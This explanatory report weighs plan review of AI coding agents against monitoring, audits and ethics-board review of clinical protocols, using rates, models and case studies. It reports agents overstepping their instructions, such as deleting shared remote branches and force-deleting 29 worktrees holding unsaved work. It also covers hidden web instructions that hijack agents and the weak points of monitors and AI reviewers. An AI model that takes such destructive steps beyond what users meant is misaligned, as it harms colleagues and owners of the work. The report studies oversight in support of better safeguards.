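# Does Reviewing an AI Agent's Plan Before It Acts Prevent Harm?

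## How plan review differs from monitoring and auditing

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving a robot. Several coding agents have a setting in which the agent writes a plan, listing the steps it intends to take, and then waits. In plan review, a person or software checks the whole plan, and the plan must pass before the agent takes its first action.

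Medical research has used plan review for decades. A scientist who wants to test a drug on patients writes a protocol, the written plan of the study, and may not enrol anyone until a committee has approved it. These committees, called institutional review boards in the US and usually research ethics committees elsewhere, are referred to here as ethics boards. They have the longest record of approving plans in advance, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence on how much harm such approval prevents compared with monitoring the work as it happens or auditing it afterward.

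### One task and four checks

Programmers who use Git, a program that records versions of code, usually do separate pieces of work on separate branches. They merge each branch into the main line when the work is finished, and the leftover branches pile up. Local branches exist only on one programmer's computer, while remote branches are on a server the whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

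Suppose the agent had first had to write a plan. It might have looked like this:

1. List all branches, with the date of the last change to each.
2. Set aside the main branch.
3. Treat every other branch with no change in 90 days as old.
4. Delete the old branches and report their names.

While Claude Code drafts a plan, it can read files and run exploratory commands, but in most sessions it cannot edit the code until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and let software check the actions that follow, approve it and review each edit personally, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. xAI's agent has a similar screen, documented in *Plan Mode*, with separate keys to approve, request changes, comment on a line or quit.

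A careful reader would object to steps 3 and 4. Step 3 judges branches by age rather than by whether anyone still needs them. Git can list the branches whose changes the current branch already contains, and Hamano's *git-branch* manual page describes those as safe to delete. Step 4 leaves unclear whether "branches" includes the ones on the server. Trail of Bits' *git-cleanup*, an add-on for Claude Code, avoids both problems by working on local branches and sorting them into merged branches, possibly related branches and active work to keep.

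Suppose the user approves the plan anyway. Afterward the log reads:

```
14:02:10  git fetch origin
14:02:14  git for-each-ref --sort=committerdate refs/remotes/origin
14:02:31  git push origin --delete fix-login payments-test search-v2
```

The last line removes three branches from the shared server. Plan review was one of four chances to catch it. Action approval checks one action just before the agent carries it out; here, a prompt would show that last line and require a yes or no. Monitoring means watching the work while it is under way, with the power to stop it. An audit inspects records after the work is done.

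| Check | When it happens | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Before the first action | The intended steps, and anything the agent found while planning | All three branches |
| Action approval | Just before one action | The exact command, with the branch names | All three branches, but nothing that an earlier action has already damaged |
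| Monitoring | During the work | Commands and their results so far | Whatever the agent has not yet reached |
| Audit | After the work | The complete log | Only what someone can restore |

Later review therefore gives the reviewer more information but less opportunity to prevent harm. A plan might mention only "old branches", while the command names `payments-test`, which the reviewer may remember a colleague on leave is still working on. A reviewer can narrow this gap by sending the plan back and asking for the branch names, which the agent can look up while planning.

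Monitoring can prevent harm only if there is time to interrupt the action. In the log above, one command deleted three branches at once, and a person watching the screen would have learned of it too late. Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees* describes a real loss of this kind. (A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a project.) After the user answered "yeah go ahead" to a clean-up, the agent ran a loop that deleted every folder in a single pass. It used Git's force option, which turns off the check that prevents the removal of folders with unsaved work.

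How much an audit can help recover depends on what was deleted. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* explains how a user can restore the branch behind a closed pull request, which is a proposal to merge. For other deleted branches, Atlassian's *How to restore a deleted branch* lists three routes: a copy on somebody's computer, a backup of the project, or Git's local log of earlier positions. None of these helped the Mergify user, who had never committed the lost work to Git.

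Products do not always keep these methods separate. xAI's plan mode blocks the agent's editing tools but leaves the shell, the program that runs typed commands, under the ordinary permission settings. An agent that is still planning could therefore delete a branch with a shell command, unless an action approval the user had left switched on stopped it. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends a read-only mode to users who want to plan without making changes.

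The reviewer can also be a program. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design in which one component writes the plan, an optional "verifier", human or automated, inspects it, and another component carries it out. In its simplest form, this design also holds the agent to the plan. Many agents are free to depart from theirs. Plan–execution divergence is any difference, harmful or not, between the approved plan and what the agent then does.

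### Ethics boards and protocols

The US rules in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require an ethics board to have at least five members. At least one must be a scientist, one must be a non-scientist, and one must have no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. To approve a study, the board must find, among other things, that risks to participants are as low as sound design allows, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the researchers will obtain informed consent.

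Governments created this system after researchers had abused people in their care. White (2020), in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, traces it from the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, which produced a ten-point code for experiments on people in 1947, through the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher reported serious ethical problems in 12 of 100 consecutive studies in one respected medical journal. In 1972 a newspaper reported that the US Public Health Service had followed 399 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years without treating them, although penicillin had proved effective by 1945. Officials had reexamined the study several times, most recently in 1969, and let it continue. Public anger led to comprehensive federal regulations in May 1974, and in July Congress set up the commission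 whose Belmont Report (1978) supplied the regulations' ethical principles.

The protocol a board reads is far longer than four lines. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a randomised trial's protocol should cover at minimum. They include who may take part, the treatment in enough detail for others to replicate it, how the researchers will define and look for harms, and when to change or stop a participant's treatment. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the international standard for trials, divides a protocol into sixteen parts covering similar topics.

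A protocol also includes plans for later checks. The SPIRIT list includes the frequency of trial monitoring, the guidelines for stopping early, and the membership of a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews a trial's results as they come in and can recommend stopping it. If there is no such committee, the protocol should explain why. The branch-cleaning plan, by contrast, has no point at which the agent must pause and no result that should make it stop.

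### What counts as preventing harm

A review prevents harm if there is less harm than there would have been without it, so a decline in harm after reviews begin isn't enough to show that they prevented it. White concludes, partly from the scarcity of recent scandals, that the regulations have made harm to participants less likely. That may well be true, but lawsuits, journalism and medical training changed over the same decades, and we can't tell from the scarcity of scandals how much of the effect was due to the boards.

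How much harm plan review prevents also depends on what other safeguards are in place. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, and according to Anthropic it would block the branch deletion. Plan review would have saved three branches if the agent had no other checks, but if Anthropic is right, the classifier would have saved the same three without it.

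A reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful plans or actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic's classifier had a miss rate of 17% (about nine actions) on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user's consent covered it. A vague step in an approved plan could lead to the same mistake.

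Reviewing a plan can increase harm if people relax their other checks because of it. When a user starts Claude Code with the option to bypass permissions, the choice to approve on the plan screen includes the words "no further prompts". A user who selects it may never see a delete command they would have rejected.

A reviewer could reduce harm by rejecting a plan, amending it, discouraging bad proposals before anyone submits them, or leaving a record for checking later conduct.

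Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests to approve single actions. This suggests that people do read plans, but it does not show how many of the rejected plans were dangerous and how many were merely not what the user wanted. Since the option for rejecting a plan is "keep planning", many of these refusals are probably requests for a better plan. A refusal also prevents harm only if nobody then does the same thing another way, such as by typing the delete command by hand.

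In the branch example, amending the plan would have been enough. Adding "local and merged branches only" to step 4 would have removed the danger and still got the job done. Ethics boards can also ask for changes, and US rules make this easier than rejection for low-risk studies, since a single experienced member may approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board may disapprove it.

A researcher who expects a refusal may never write the protocol, and the board's files won't show that. A board that turns nothing down could therefore be useless, or it could be deterring people from submitting outrageous proposals, and we can't tell which from its approval rate. It is hard to see much of this deterrent effect in the branch example, where the user has no reason to expect trouble and the agent has no reputation to protect. It might matter more in a company where a colleague reads the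 plans.

An approved plan gives an auditor a record to check the log against. If the plan covered only merged local branches, the last line of the log clearly departs from it. If the auditor has only the request to "clean up old branches", someone could argue that the agent did as the user asked. Del Rosario and colleagues count this among the advantages of planning first, and Chan and colleagues call the protocol "the most important record of planned methods and conduct". Somebody still has to compare the log with the plan while there is time to restore the branches or at least correct the next run.

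### How far the comparison with ethics boards holds

In both settings, a reviewer judges a text before anyone acts on it, relies largely on the proposer's own description, and can approve, ask for changes or refuse. Approval does not guarantee what happens next in either setting. These similarities are enough to make the boards' failures informative about plan review. If a reviewer with weeks to study a detailed protocol cannot spot a certain kind of harm in it, a programmer glancing at a four-line plan probably cannot either.

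The successes of ethics boards are weaker evidence for plan review, because the boards do more than review plans. Under the eCFR, a board re-examines many studies at least once a year, may send someone to observe the research, and can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. A good record would therefore reflect both plan review and some monitoring.

The number of cases also differs. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. There are fewer plans to review because each covers many actions, but someone who gives an agent several jobs a day may still have several plans to read. Repetition on that scale encourages rubber-stamping, or approving without an examination that could have led to refusal.

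The time spent on each case differs just as sharply. Except for low-risk studies that qualify for a quicker procedure, US rules require a majority of the review board to meet, including at least one non-scientist. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user can approve a plan by pressing Shift+Tab once at the approval prompt, and the same keys switch modes elsewhere in the program.

Reviewers of agent plans and reviewers of clinical trial protocols also read different kinds of documents. An agent's plan can even be empty, and xAI's approval screen will still open. Trial protocols have gaps too, and Chan and colleagues note that many do not adequately describe how the researchers will measure adverse events. An agent's plan may have an advantage here because it can list exact commands, which software could then compare with the log line by line. That comparison isn't possible for a protocol that dozens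 of doctors will follow for two years.

Plans in both fields change along the way, but the fields differ in whether those changes are reviewed. *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026) reports that more than 75% of trial protocols need at least one substantial amendment, and that the average is 3.3 per protocol. Under the US rules, researchers must get the board's approval before making a change, unless it is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants. An amendment to a large, late-stage (phase III) trial can add nearly three months. In Claude Code, approving the plan ends plan mode, and there is no second plan review unless the user switches back to it. If the agent finds something unexpected at step 1, it can adjust steps 2 to 4 on its own, subject only to any approvals still required for individual actions.

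The last difference is who is responsible for the result. The European Medicines Agency guideline sets out separate duties for the ethics board, the investigator who conducts the trial and the sponsor responsible for it. US rules bar board members from reviewing any project in which they have a conflicting interest. An agent cannot be held responsible, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around it. The person who approves the agent's plan is usually the one who set the task and wants it finished, while colleagues whose branches are on the server have no say.

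## Which harms a review in advance can stop, in theory

For plan review to stop a harm, something in the plan must reveal the danger, and the reviewer must flag it. The flag must then lead to a refusal or an amendment that actually removes the danger, and the agent must keep to the amended plan. One failure anywhere lets the harm through, so the share of harm stopped is a product:

**share of harm stopped = visibility × flagging × correction × adherence**

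Each factor is a proportion of the cases that reached that step. For example, flagging is the chance that the reviewer objects to a harm the plan reveals, and adherence is the share of properly corrected plans that the agent follows. Multiplying the factors is therefore valid even if they influence one another. But a figure measured on ordinary plans may not apply, because agents might follow a plan less often after a reviewer has made it more restrictive.

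### An invented example

Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 plans in a year, and 100 of those plans would each lead to one harm of equal size. All the numbers in this example are invented. Of the 100 harms, 60 are visible in the plans (visibility 0.6), and the reviewer flags 30 of those (flagging 0.5). All 30 plans get an adequate correction (correction 1), and the agents follow 24 of the corrected plans (adherence 0.8), so review stops 24 harms. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer also blocks about 495 of the 9,900 harmless plans. At three minutes a plan, reading all the plans takes 500 hours, or about 21 hours for each harm stopped.

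| Factor | Value in the example | Harms stopped if this factor alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 0.6 | 40 |
| Flagging | 0.5 | 48 |
| Correction | 1 | 24 (no change) |
| Adherence | 0.8 | 30 |

Halving any one factor cuts the number of harms stopped from 24 to 12. Even a reviewer who caught every visible harm would fail to stop 52 of the 100, because 40 never appear in a plan and the agents ignore the corrections for another 12. With four factors of 0.9, review would still stop only 66% of the harm.

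The 40 invisible harms could arise because a step is too vague, like "delete the old branches", or because the danger depends on a fact the reviewer doesn't know. They could also arise if the agent reads a web page halfway through the job and hidden instructions on the page hijack it. Harm from plan–execution divergence also counts as invisible if the approved plan was harmless.

A reviewer can raise visibility by demanding more detail, but the extra detail takes time to read. Suppose listing every branch by name raises visibility to 0.8 but doubles the reading time, which tires the reviewer and lowers flagging to 0.4. Review then stops about 26 harms instead of 24, and takes 1,000 hours instead of 500.

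Assuming a correction factor of 1 is optimistic, because an agent can change its plan in response to an objection without removing the harm. For example, if the reviewer objects that 90 days is too short a time to call a branch old, and the agent changes it to 180, it could still delete a colleague's branch that has been neglected for longer than that.

The assumption that all harms are the same size matters more. If one of the 100 harms were as bad as the other 99 combined, review would stop about 62% of the total harm if it caught that one and about 12% if it didn't. The number of incidents prevented would be nearly the same in both cases.

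### Rare harms and false alarms

The reviewer in the example catches half of the visible harms and wrongly flags only one harmless plan in twenty, yet under 6% of the reviewer's flags are correct (30 of 525). This is because the base rate, the share of all plans that are harmful, is only 1%. If it were 10%, the same reviewer would raise 300 correct flags and 450 false ones. If it were 0.1%, the reviewer would raise 3 correct flags and about 500 false ones, and would still spend 500 hours reading.

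Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because break-ins to computer systems are rare, the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for them. The same reasoning applies to monitoring agents. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for rogue agents, reports that its best detector caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In its test set, where 8.1% of runs were rogue, about 60% of alerts were correct. If only 1% of runs were rogue, as in the invented example, the same detection and false alarm rates would make only about 15% of alerts correct.

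The rate of false alarms also depends on what harmless work the agents do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several detectors flagged harmless runs more often when those runs were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A team whose agents often delete things for legitimate reasons should therefore expect more false alarms than a team whose agents mostly write documentation. The paper also reports that one detector would give 12.2 false alerts for every true one if attackers had hijacked 2% of runs.

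A false alarm takes up time because the agent waits while somebody reads the objection and answers it. At 20 minutes each, 495 false alarms add 165 hours, which brings the total time spent on review to 665 hours, or about 28 hours per harm stopped. Review is then worthwhile only if the average harm is worse than losing 28 hours of work. A leaked customer database is far worse than that, while three deleted branches that a colleague can restore from a laptop in ten minutes are far less serious.

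Reviewers could save time by checking only the plans that include a step nobody could undo. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 plans include such a step, and those plans account for 80 of the 100 harms. Reviewing only those would take 100 hours, stop about 19 harms and raise 96 false alarms. That is most of the harms that reviewing every plan would stop, in a fifth of the time. But someone has to pick out the risky plans by reading or scanning them, so reviewers would miss any plan that doesn't mention a deletion it involves.

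### Monitoring and the point of no return

A monitor sees commands and results, so it can catch harm that no plan reveals. But it must notice the first sign of trouble and stop the agent before the irreversible step. In the branch-deletion log, the only hint was a harmless command to list the remote branches, and a program might have been able to react in the 17 seconds between that command and the deletion.

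Operators, the people or companies that run agents, can sometimes extend the time in which an action can be undone. If a server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, a deletion found by an audit in that time can be reversed. An email that has already reached a stranger can't be taken back in this way. Plan review is therefore most valuable when the danger is visible in the plan and the agent would do the damage in one quick, irreversible step. Slow damage, such as an agent gradually filling a database with wrong entries, leaves more time for monitoring to catch it.

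Suppose the example also includes a monitor, a sign appears in time for half of all harms, and the monitor acts on 80% of those signs. Monitoring alone would then stop 40 of the 100 harms. If the monitor does equally well on the harms that plan review stops and on those it misses, it will stop 40% of the 76 that review leaves, or about 30. Together, the two checks would stop about 54.

Plan review stops 24 harms that would occur with no checks. The monitor alone would catch about ten of these, so adding plan review to the monitor stops 14 more. The reading still takes 500 hours, or about 35 hours per additional harm stopped instead of 21.

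### Checks that miss the same cases

The total of 54 assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the monitor would have stopped every harm that plan review stops, the total is 40 and plan review adds nothing. If the two never stop the same harm, the total is 64. How well each check does alone doesn't determine which case applies.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the mathematics for people looking for faults in programs. They give each fault a difficulty, meaning the chance that a particular method misses it. A method's overall miss rate is the average of these difficulties. Even if two methods work separately on every fault, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen one is

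**miss rate of A × miss rate of B + covariance of their difficulties**

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for it. When people use the same method twice, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. A second round of the same check can therefore never do better than it would if the two rounds missed faults independently, and it does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others.

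The effect can be large. Suppose half of the harms are obvious and a reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and the reviewer misses 90%. That reviewer misses 50% overall. Two reviewers with these miss rates would together miss 25% if their errors were independent, but they miss 41% because both tend to miss the subtle harms. If the second reviewer instead misses 90% of the obvious harms and 10% of the subtle ones, together they miss only 9%.

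Littlewood and colleagues recount that experiments with separately written programs found that failures tended to be highly dependent, although engineers had hoped they would be independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports one such experiment.

AI reviewers have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. All nine differed from the majority view of 100 people on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by Kohli's formula the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). The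 models were not judging plans, and people disagreed about many of the items, but a test on choosing the better of two answers gave a similar figure.

Choosing a second reviewer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using more capable models may not help either, because models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

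Giving the second check different information seems more promising. A monitor that sees the name `payments-test` has evidence that the plan reviewer lacked. But this advantage disappears if the monitor treats the approved plan as permission, much as Anthropic's classifier misjudged what users had consented to. In that case, if the reviewer missed a dangerous step, the approval causes the monitor to miss it too.

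### Rules in advance and liability afterward

Whether anyone will spend 500 hours on review depends partly on who bears the harm. If each harm creates five hours of work for the operator and 40 for other people, review that takes 28 hours per harm prevented saves time overall, but the operator loses time. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. As remedies, they have long compared regulation, which demands precautions before anything goes wrong, with liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterward.

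In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability with regulation on four considerations. Liability looks better if the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator would. It also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts act only after someone is harmed. Regulation looks better if those people could not afford to pay for the harm, or if they might never be sued.

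*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) formalises the first, third and fourth of these. People spend *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society does best if each person minimises *x + p(x)h*. Under liability, people instead minimise *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit and *y* is their total wealth. Someone who could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit will take only as much care as if the harm were $30,000. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator knows only the range of risks, not which person poses which risk, and so must set one standard for everybody. That standard is too strict for the safest people and too lax for the most dangerous.

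The working paper behind the model, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), includes a numerical example with harms spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. The best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard if people own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, or own $70,000 and face a 65% chance. In both cases, combining liability with a standard is better still, and the best standard falls to $70 and $76 respectively, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the more dangerous people take more care than the minimum. If people own $60,000 and face a 50% chance, the standard does better than liability alone, and adding liability to it changes nothing.

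Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that injurers cannot pay or escape being sued. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, but nobody knows in advance exactly how much care the court will demand. Firms that are only slightly unsure take more care than is socially ideal, because a little extra care makes a finding of negligence much less likely. Firms that are very unsure take too little, because extra care does little to change their odds in court.

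A minimum standard set in advance corrects the shortfall in care but makes things worse where firms are already too cautious. Kolstad and colleagues also find that the best minimum is normally below the ideal level of care, because liability makes firms exceed the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, treat the case for combining a standard with liability as a conjecture and set out to complete it.

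Reviewing every plan in advance can cost far more than investigating only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, supposes that it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers. A regulator who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so if restaurants with sprinklers have a 1% chance of a harmful fire, the expected cost is $5 per restaurant. Courts can therefore afford to examine each case much more thoroughly. Similarly, in 500 hours people could spend three minutes on each of 10,000 agent plans, or five hours on each of 100 harmful incidents. But an investigation afterward prevents harm only if someone expected it and was more careful as a result, or if people learn from it before the next run.

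### When an agent acts and its operator pays

In these models, the person who decides how much care to take also pays for the harm. With an agent, the operator pays, but the agent picks the individual steps and bears none of the loss. Liability can still persuade the operator to switch on plan review or withhold the permission to delete, but it cannot make the agent choose each step more carefully. *How to Count AIs* (2026) concludes that holding people accountable will not be enough, and that the law will have to give agents themselves incentives. That argument assumes that agents have goals of their own and pursue them in ways their principals can't predict. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests the more conventional approach of holding liable those who design, deploy and supervise agents. This would at least cover the developer, who decides, for example, whether approving a plan can also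 switch off later prompts.

Shavell's assumption that people know their own risks best is only partly true for AI agents. The operator knows which branches matter, but the developer can study many users' sessions and is better placed to know how often the agent misreads "clean up". An extension of Shavell's model covers a similar case, in which only the person creating the risk knows one part of it and only the regulator knows another part, which is common to everyone. The case for advance rules is stronger if people underestimate the common part, as a first-time user of an agent easily might. If they overestimate it, they may already be careful enough that the best standard is zero, as in one version of the numerical example.

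Plan review also differs from the regulation in Shavell's model because a reviewer can treat each case separately. A uniform standard such as "never delete a remote branch" would block plenty of useful work, but a reviewer who knows the project can approve one deletion and refuse another. An outside reviewer without that knowledge would be closer to Shavell's regulator.

Operators may also be unable to pay for the harm their agents cause, or may never have to. A one-person firm can run an agent with access to a client's entire customer file, and the damage from a leak could easily exceed everything the firm owns. Responsibility is also hard to trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harmful purchase by an agent with five joint causes, including the vendor's web page, the model that followed it and the agent's authority to place orders. It argues that no liability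 rule can work without a record linking decisions to actions. Coding agents can supply much of that record, which makes the harm they cause easier to investigate than, say, a cancer that may have come from a workplace. But a log of commands doesn't settle which of several companies should have prevented the harm, a difficulty that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the "many-hands problem".

The uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues describe probably applies in full to reviewing an agent's plan. They gave the example of genetic engineering, then a new technology, where nobody could predict the legal standard. How carefully a court would expect someone to read an agent's plan is similarly hard to predict today. If the uncertainty is great enough, their model implies that operators will take too little care and that a modest compulsory minimum would help. One such minimum would be to require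 review only for plans with irreversible steps that affect other people.

Of the theory's assumptions, the one that fits plan review worst is that advance checks work. Shavell assumes that regulators verify precautions without error, and Kolstad and colleagues assume perfect enforcement of the minimum, but in the invented example the reviewer overlooks half of the visible dangers and the agents disregard a fifth of the corrections. The effect of approval on the operator's liability therefore matters. Shavell argues that meeting a regulation should not protect anyone from a negligence claim, because courts can examine more aspects of behaviour than regulators can. This argument is even stronger for an approved plan, because if approval gave the operator immunity, a review that stopped 24 harms would remove much of the operator's reason to prevent the other 76.

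## Ethics boards observed and tested

The reviewer in the invented example flags half of the dangers visible in a plan. Researchers have studied how real ethics boards perform by recording their meetings, counting their decisions and sending them protocols with planted faults. This work shows fairly clearly what boards pay attention to, but much less clearly how much harm they prevent.

In a 2011 systematic review, Abbott and Grady examined 43 studies that evaluated US boards. They called for clearer expectations of ethics review and for data on the risks that participants actually face, according to *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* by Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015). Nicholls and colleagues searched more widely, including work from other countries, and found 198 studies published between 1979 and 2014. Of these, 147 assessed administrative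 processes, including one that counted the sheets of A4 paper used in a review. Only seven studied research participants.

### What boards discuss

In the closest study of boards at work, *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten leading US academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009, covering 104 protocol reviews. They also compared each application with seven requirements of the Common Rule, the main federal regulations on research with people. When an application did not adequately address a requirement that applied to the proposed study, they checked whether the board raised it.

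Of the 104 reviews, boards discussed informed consent in 102 and raised questions or asked for changes about it in 92 (88%). They were less thorough on the other six requirements.

| Requirement | Reviews where the application left a gap | Reviews where the board never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Weighing risk against benefit | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Selecting participants fairly | 52 | 31 (60%) |
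| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Protecting privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

In total, boards ignored 152 of these 391 gaps, or 39%. The most common gap was in the comparison of risk with benefit. Boards ignored more than half of those, although that comparison is a condition of approval. They also ignored more than half of the gaps in safety monitoring, which could weaken later checks too.

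These percentages do not measure how often boards missed a danger, because a gap in an application may not hide one, and members may have weighed the risks silently while reading or settled a point with the researcher before the meeting. Still, a board is unlikely to demand a change on a matter that nobody raises. If some of the 91 gaps on risk and benefit hid a real danger, and boards discussed those no more often than the others, then boards flagged at most 43% of those dangerous gaps in the meeting.

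In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, an article about the study, Lidz called the discussions thoughtful and serious, but added, "They just sometimes don't cover everything." The article also suggests having staff check privacy protections against a list so that boards have more time for safety and risk.

Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, suggest that committees spend so much of their time on consent because the wording of a form looks like something they can settle. Whether a risk is reasonable is harder to decide, because it depends partly on value judgements that have no clearly right answer. A programmer reviewing an agent's plan could easily focus on wording too, and tidy up the description of step 4 without asking whether old branches do enough harm to be worth deleting.

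Board review may not have made consent forms much better. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum (1978) studied boards at 61 institutions and the research those boards reviewed in the year to June 1975. More changes concerned consent forms and procedures than anything else. Yet the amended forms did not differ significantly from the originals in readability or completeness, according to the summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. In terms of the four factors, the boards flagged a problem and got a correction, but the correction achieved little. The finding is half a century old, and an average score could miss one added sentence about a serious side effect. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every amendment prevented harm.

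### Approvals, amendments and refusals

Boards hardly ever refuse a study outright. Chlebowski (1984), another of the studies that the National Academies summarise, followed one teaching hospital's board for a year. Of 168 new protocols, the board approved 28% without comment and 64% with comments, deferred 8% and disapproved none. Researchers dropped four of the 13 deferred protocols and resubmitted the other nine, which the board approved. In Cleary (1987), heads of political science departments reported that boards had cleared 159 protocols unchanged and 22 after changes, and had refused none.

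Amendments are far more common than rejections, and seem to have become so early on. In a 1969 survey of 300 boards, Barber and colleagues found that 34% had never modified or rejected a project. A few years later, the boards that Gray and colleagues studied modified half of all projects or asked for more information about them, and approved 44% as submitted; data were missing for the rest. These boards varied widely, with 14% modifying every study they saw and 22% modifying no more than a third.

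Refusal rates are therefore a poor way to compare boards with people who review agents' plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, a far higher share than Chlebowski's board refuses, but many of their rejections are probably requests for a better plan. The closer equivalent is the share of protocols that a board comments on, changes or defers. That share was 72% at Chlebowski's board and about 50% in the study by Gray and colleagues.

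One way to tell whether boards with high approval rates are lax is to have someone else read what they approved. In the 1990s, a federal committee investigating Cold War radiation experiments did this with 125 protocols that federal agencies had recently approved and funded, 84 of which involved radiation. Two people read the documents for each protocol and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 68% of the protocols a 1 or a 2, and 14% a 4 or a 5. The protocols rated 4 or 5 all involved more than minimal risk. One reason for the poor ratings was that some consent forms suggested patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely.

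One in seven is a lot for protocols that had already passed. But we can't calculate the boards' miss rate from it, because nobody knows how many equally worrying protocols they had stopped or repaired. The miss rate would be 50% if they had caught as many as they let through, and 10% if they had caught nine times as many. The second readers also had only the documents, and talking to the researcher might have resolved some of their worries.

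### One protocol before several boards

Boards judging the same study often disagree. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, describe a city where one university's board would often amend or even refuse a proposal that a nearby university's board had approved without amendment. They suspect that a board's make-up influences its decisions, and cite a study by Kimmel (1991) of how psychologists judged hypothetical research. Respondents who stressed the ethical costs tended to be women, recent graduates in fields such as counselling, and people employed in services. Those who stressed the benefits tended to be men with older doctorates in basic research fields.

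The story of the two universities comes from Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985), who also ran an experiment in which they sent hypothetical proposals to 157 university boards. The proposals treated participants identically but differed in how politically sensitive the research question was, and boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones. Since the danger to participants was the same in both versions, the extra rejections did nothing to protect them and were what this report calls false alarms.

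Boards do not always disagree. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes how 14 sites handled a standard protocol for a hospital improvement study. All 14 approved it without revisions, and 13 reviewed it independently. Boards probably agree on easy cases and disagree on those that call for judgement. That would slightly strengthen the case for adding a second reviewer, because two boards that disagree about hard cases do not always miss the same faults.

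### Planted faults and a fictitious device

Measuring a board's miss rate directly requires knowing what is wrong with a protocol before the board sees it. Goldman and Katz (1982) wrote three protocols, each with serious ethical problems, flaws in the scientific design and an incomplete consent form, and sent all three to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges. Twenty-two of the boards reviewed them and documented their judgements.

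The boards' verdicts varied. Most objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify what was missing. The National Academies also say that "a substantial number" approved the flawed designs, but they give no count, and the statement is hard to reconcile with the paper's own abstract. The safer finding is that the boards were inconsistent.

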